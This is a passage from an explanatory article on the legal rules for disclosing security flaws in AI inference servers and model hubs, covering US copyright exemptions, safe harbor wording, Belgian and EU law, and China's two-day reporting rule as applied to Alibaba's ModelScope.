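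A second law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, with an exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who grants these exemptions, declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. Someone looking for a bug in an inference server therefore has clearer protection than someone testing whether a model discriminates.

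The June executive order makes authorisation more important because it directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order doesn't make lawful research illegal, but most finders now use AI tools, and there is no explicit exception for those who break a program's rules in good faith.

CISA's guide includes sample safe harbor wording in which the company treats research under its policy as authorised and promises not to sue the finder. If somebody else sues, the company promises only to make that authorisation known. An inference provider often rents its machines from a cloud company and runs other people's models on them, so its promise may not cover everyone a test affects. The provider should state whose permission the finder still needs.

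Legal protection for good-faith security researchers varies by country in Europe. Belgium has protected them since 2023 if they meet certain conditions, including promptly reporting the vulnerability to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) doesn't create similar protection across the EU.

### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, are stricter than the CRA. A company that provides such a product in China must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. That ministry and the Ministry of Public Security enforce the rules.

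For Alibaba's ModelScope, the two-day limit would most clearly apply to flaws in the software that users download. Companies that operate online services have a separate duty to repair flaws promptly. It is less clear that either duty covers a malicious model that somebody uploads, unless the model exploits a flaw in ModelScope's own software.

In 2021 an Alibaba Cloud researcher found the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation. Under this system, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba launched ModelScope the following year. It hasn't said publicly whether the case affected how the hub handles reports, but the suspension gives its staff a reason to meet the deadline.

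The rules also generally bar finders from publishing a flaw before a fix is available, and they bar finders from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in China could privately report a flaw in Transformers to Hugging Face, but she couldn't ask CERT/CC for help if Hugging Face ignored her. If a researcher elsewhere reports a flaw to ModelScope, the Chinese government may learn of it within two days, long before most embargoes end.
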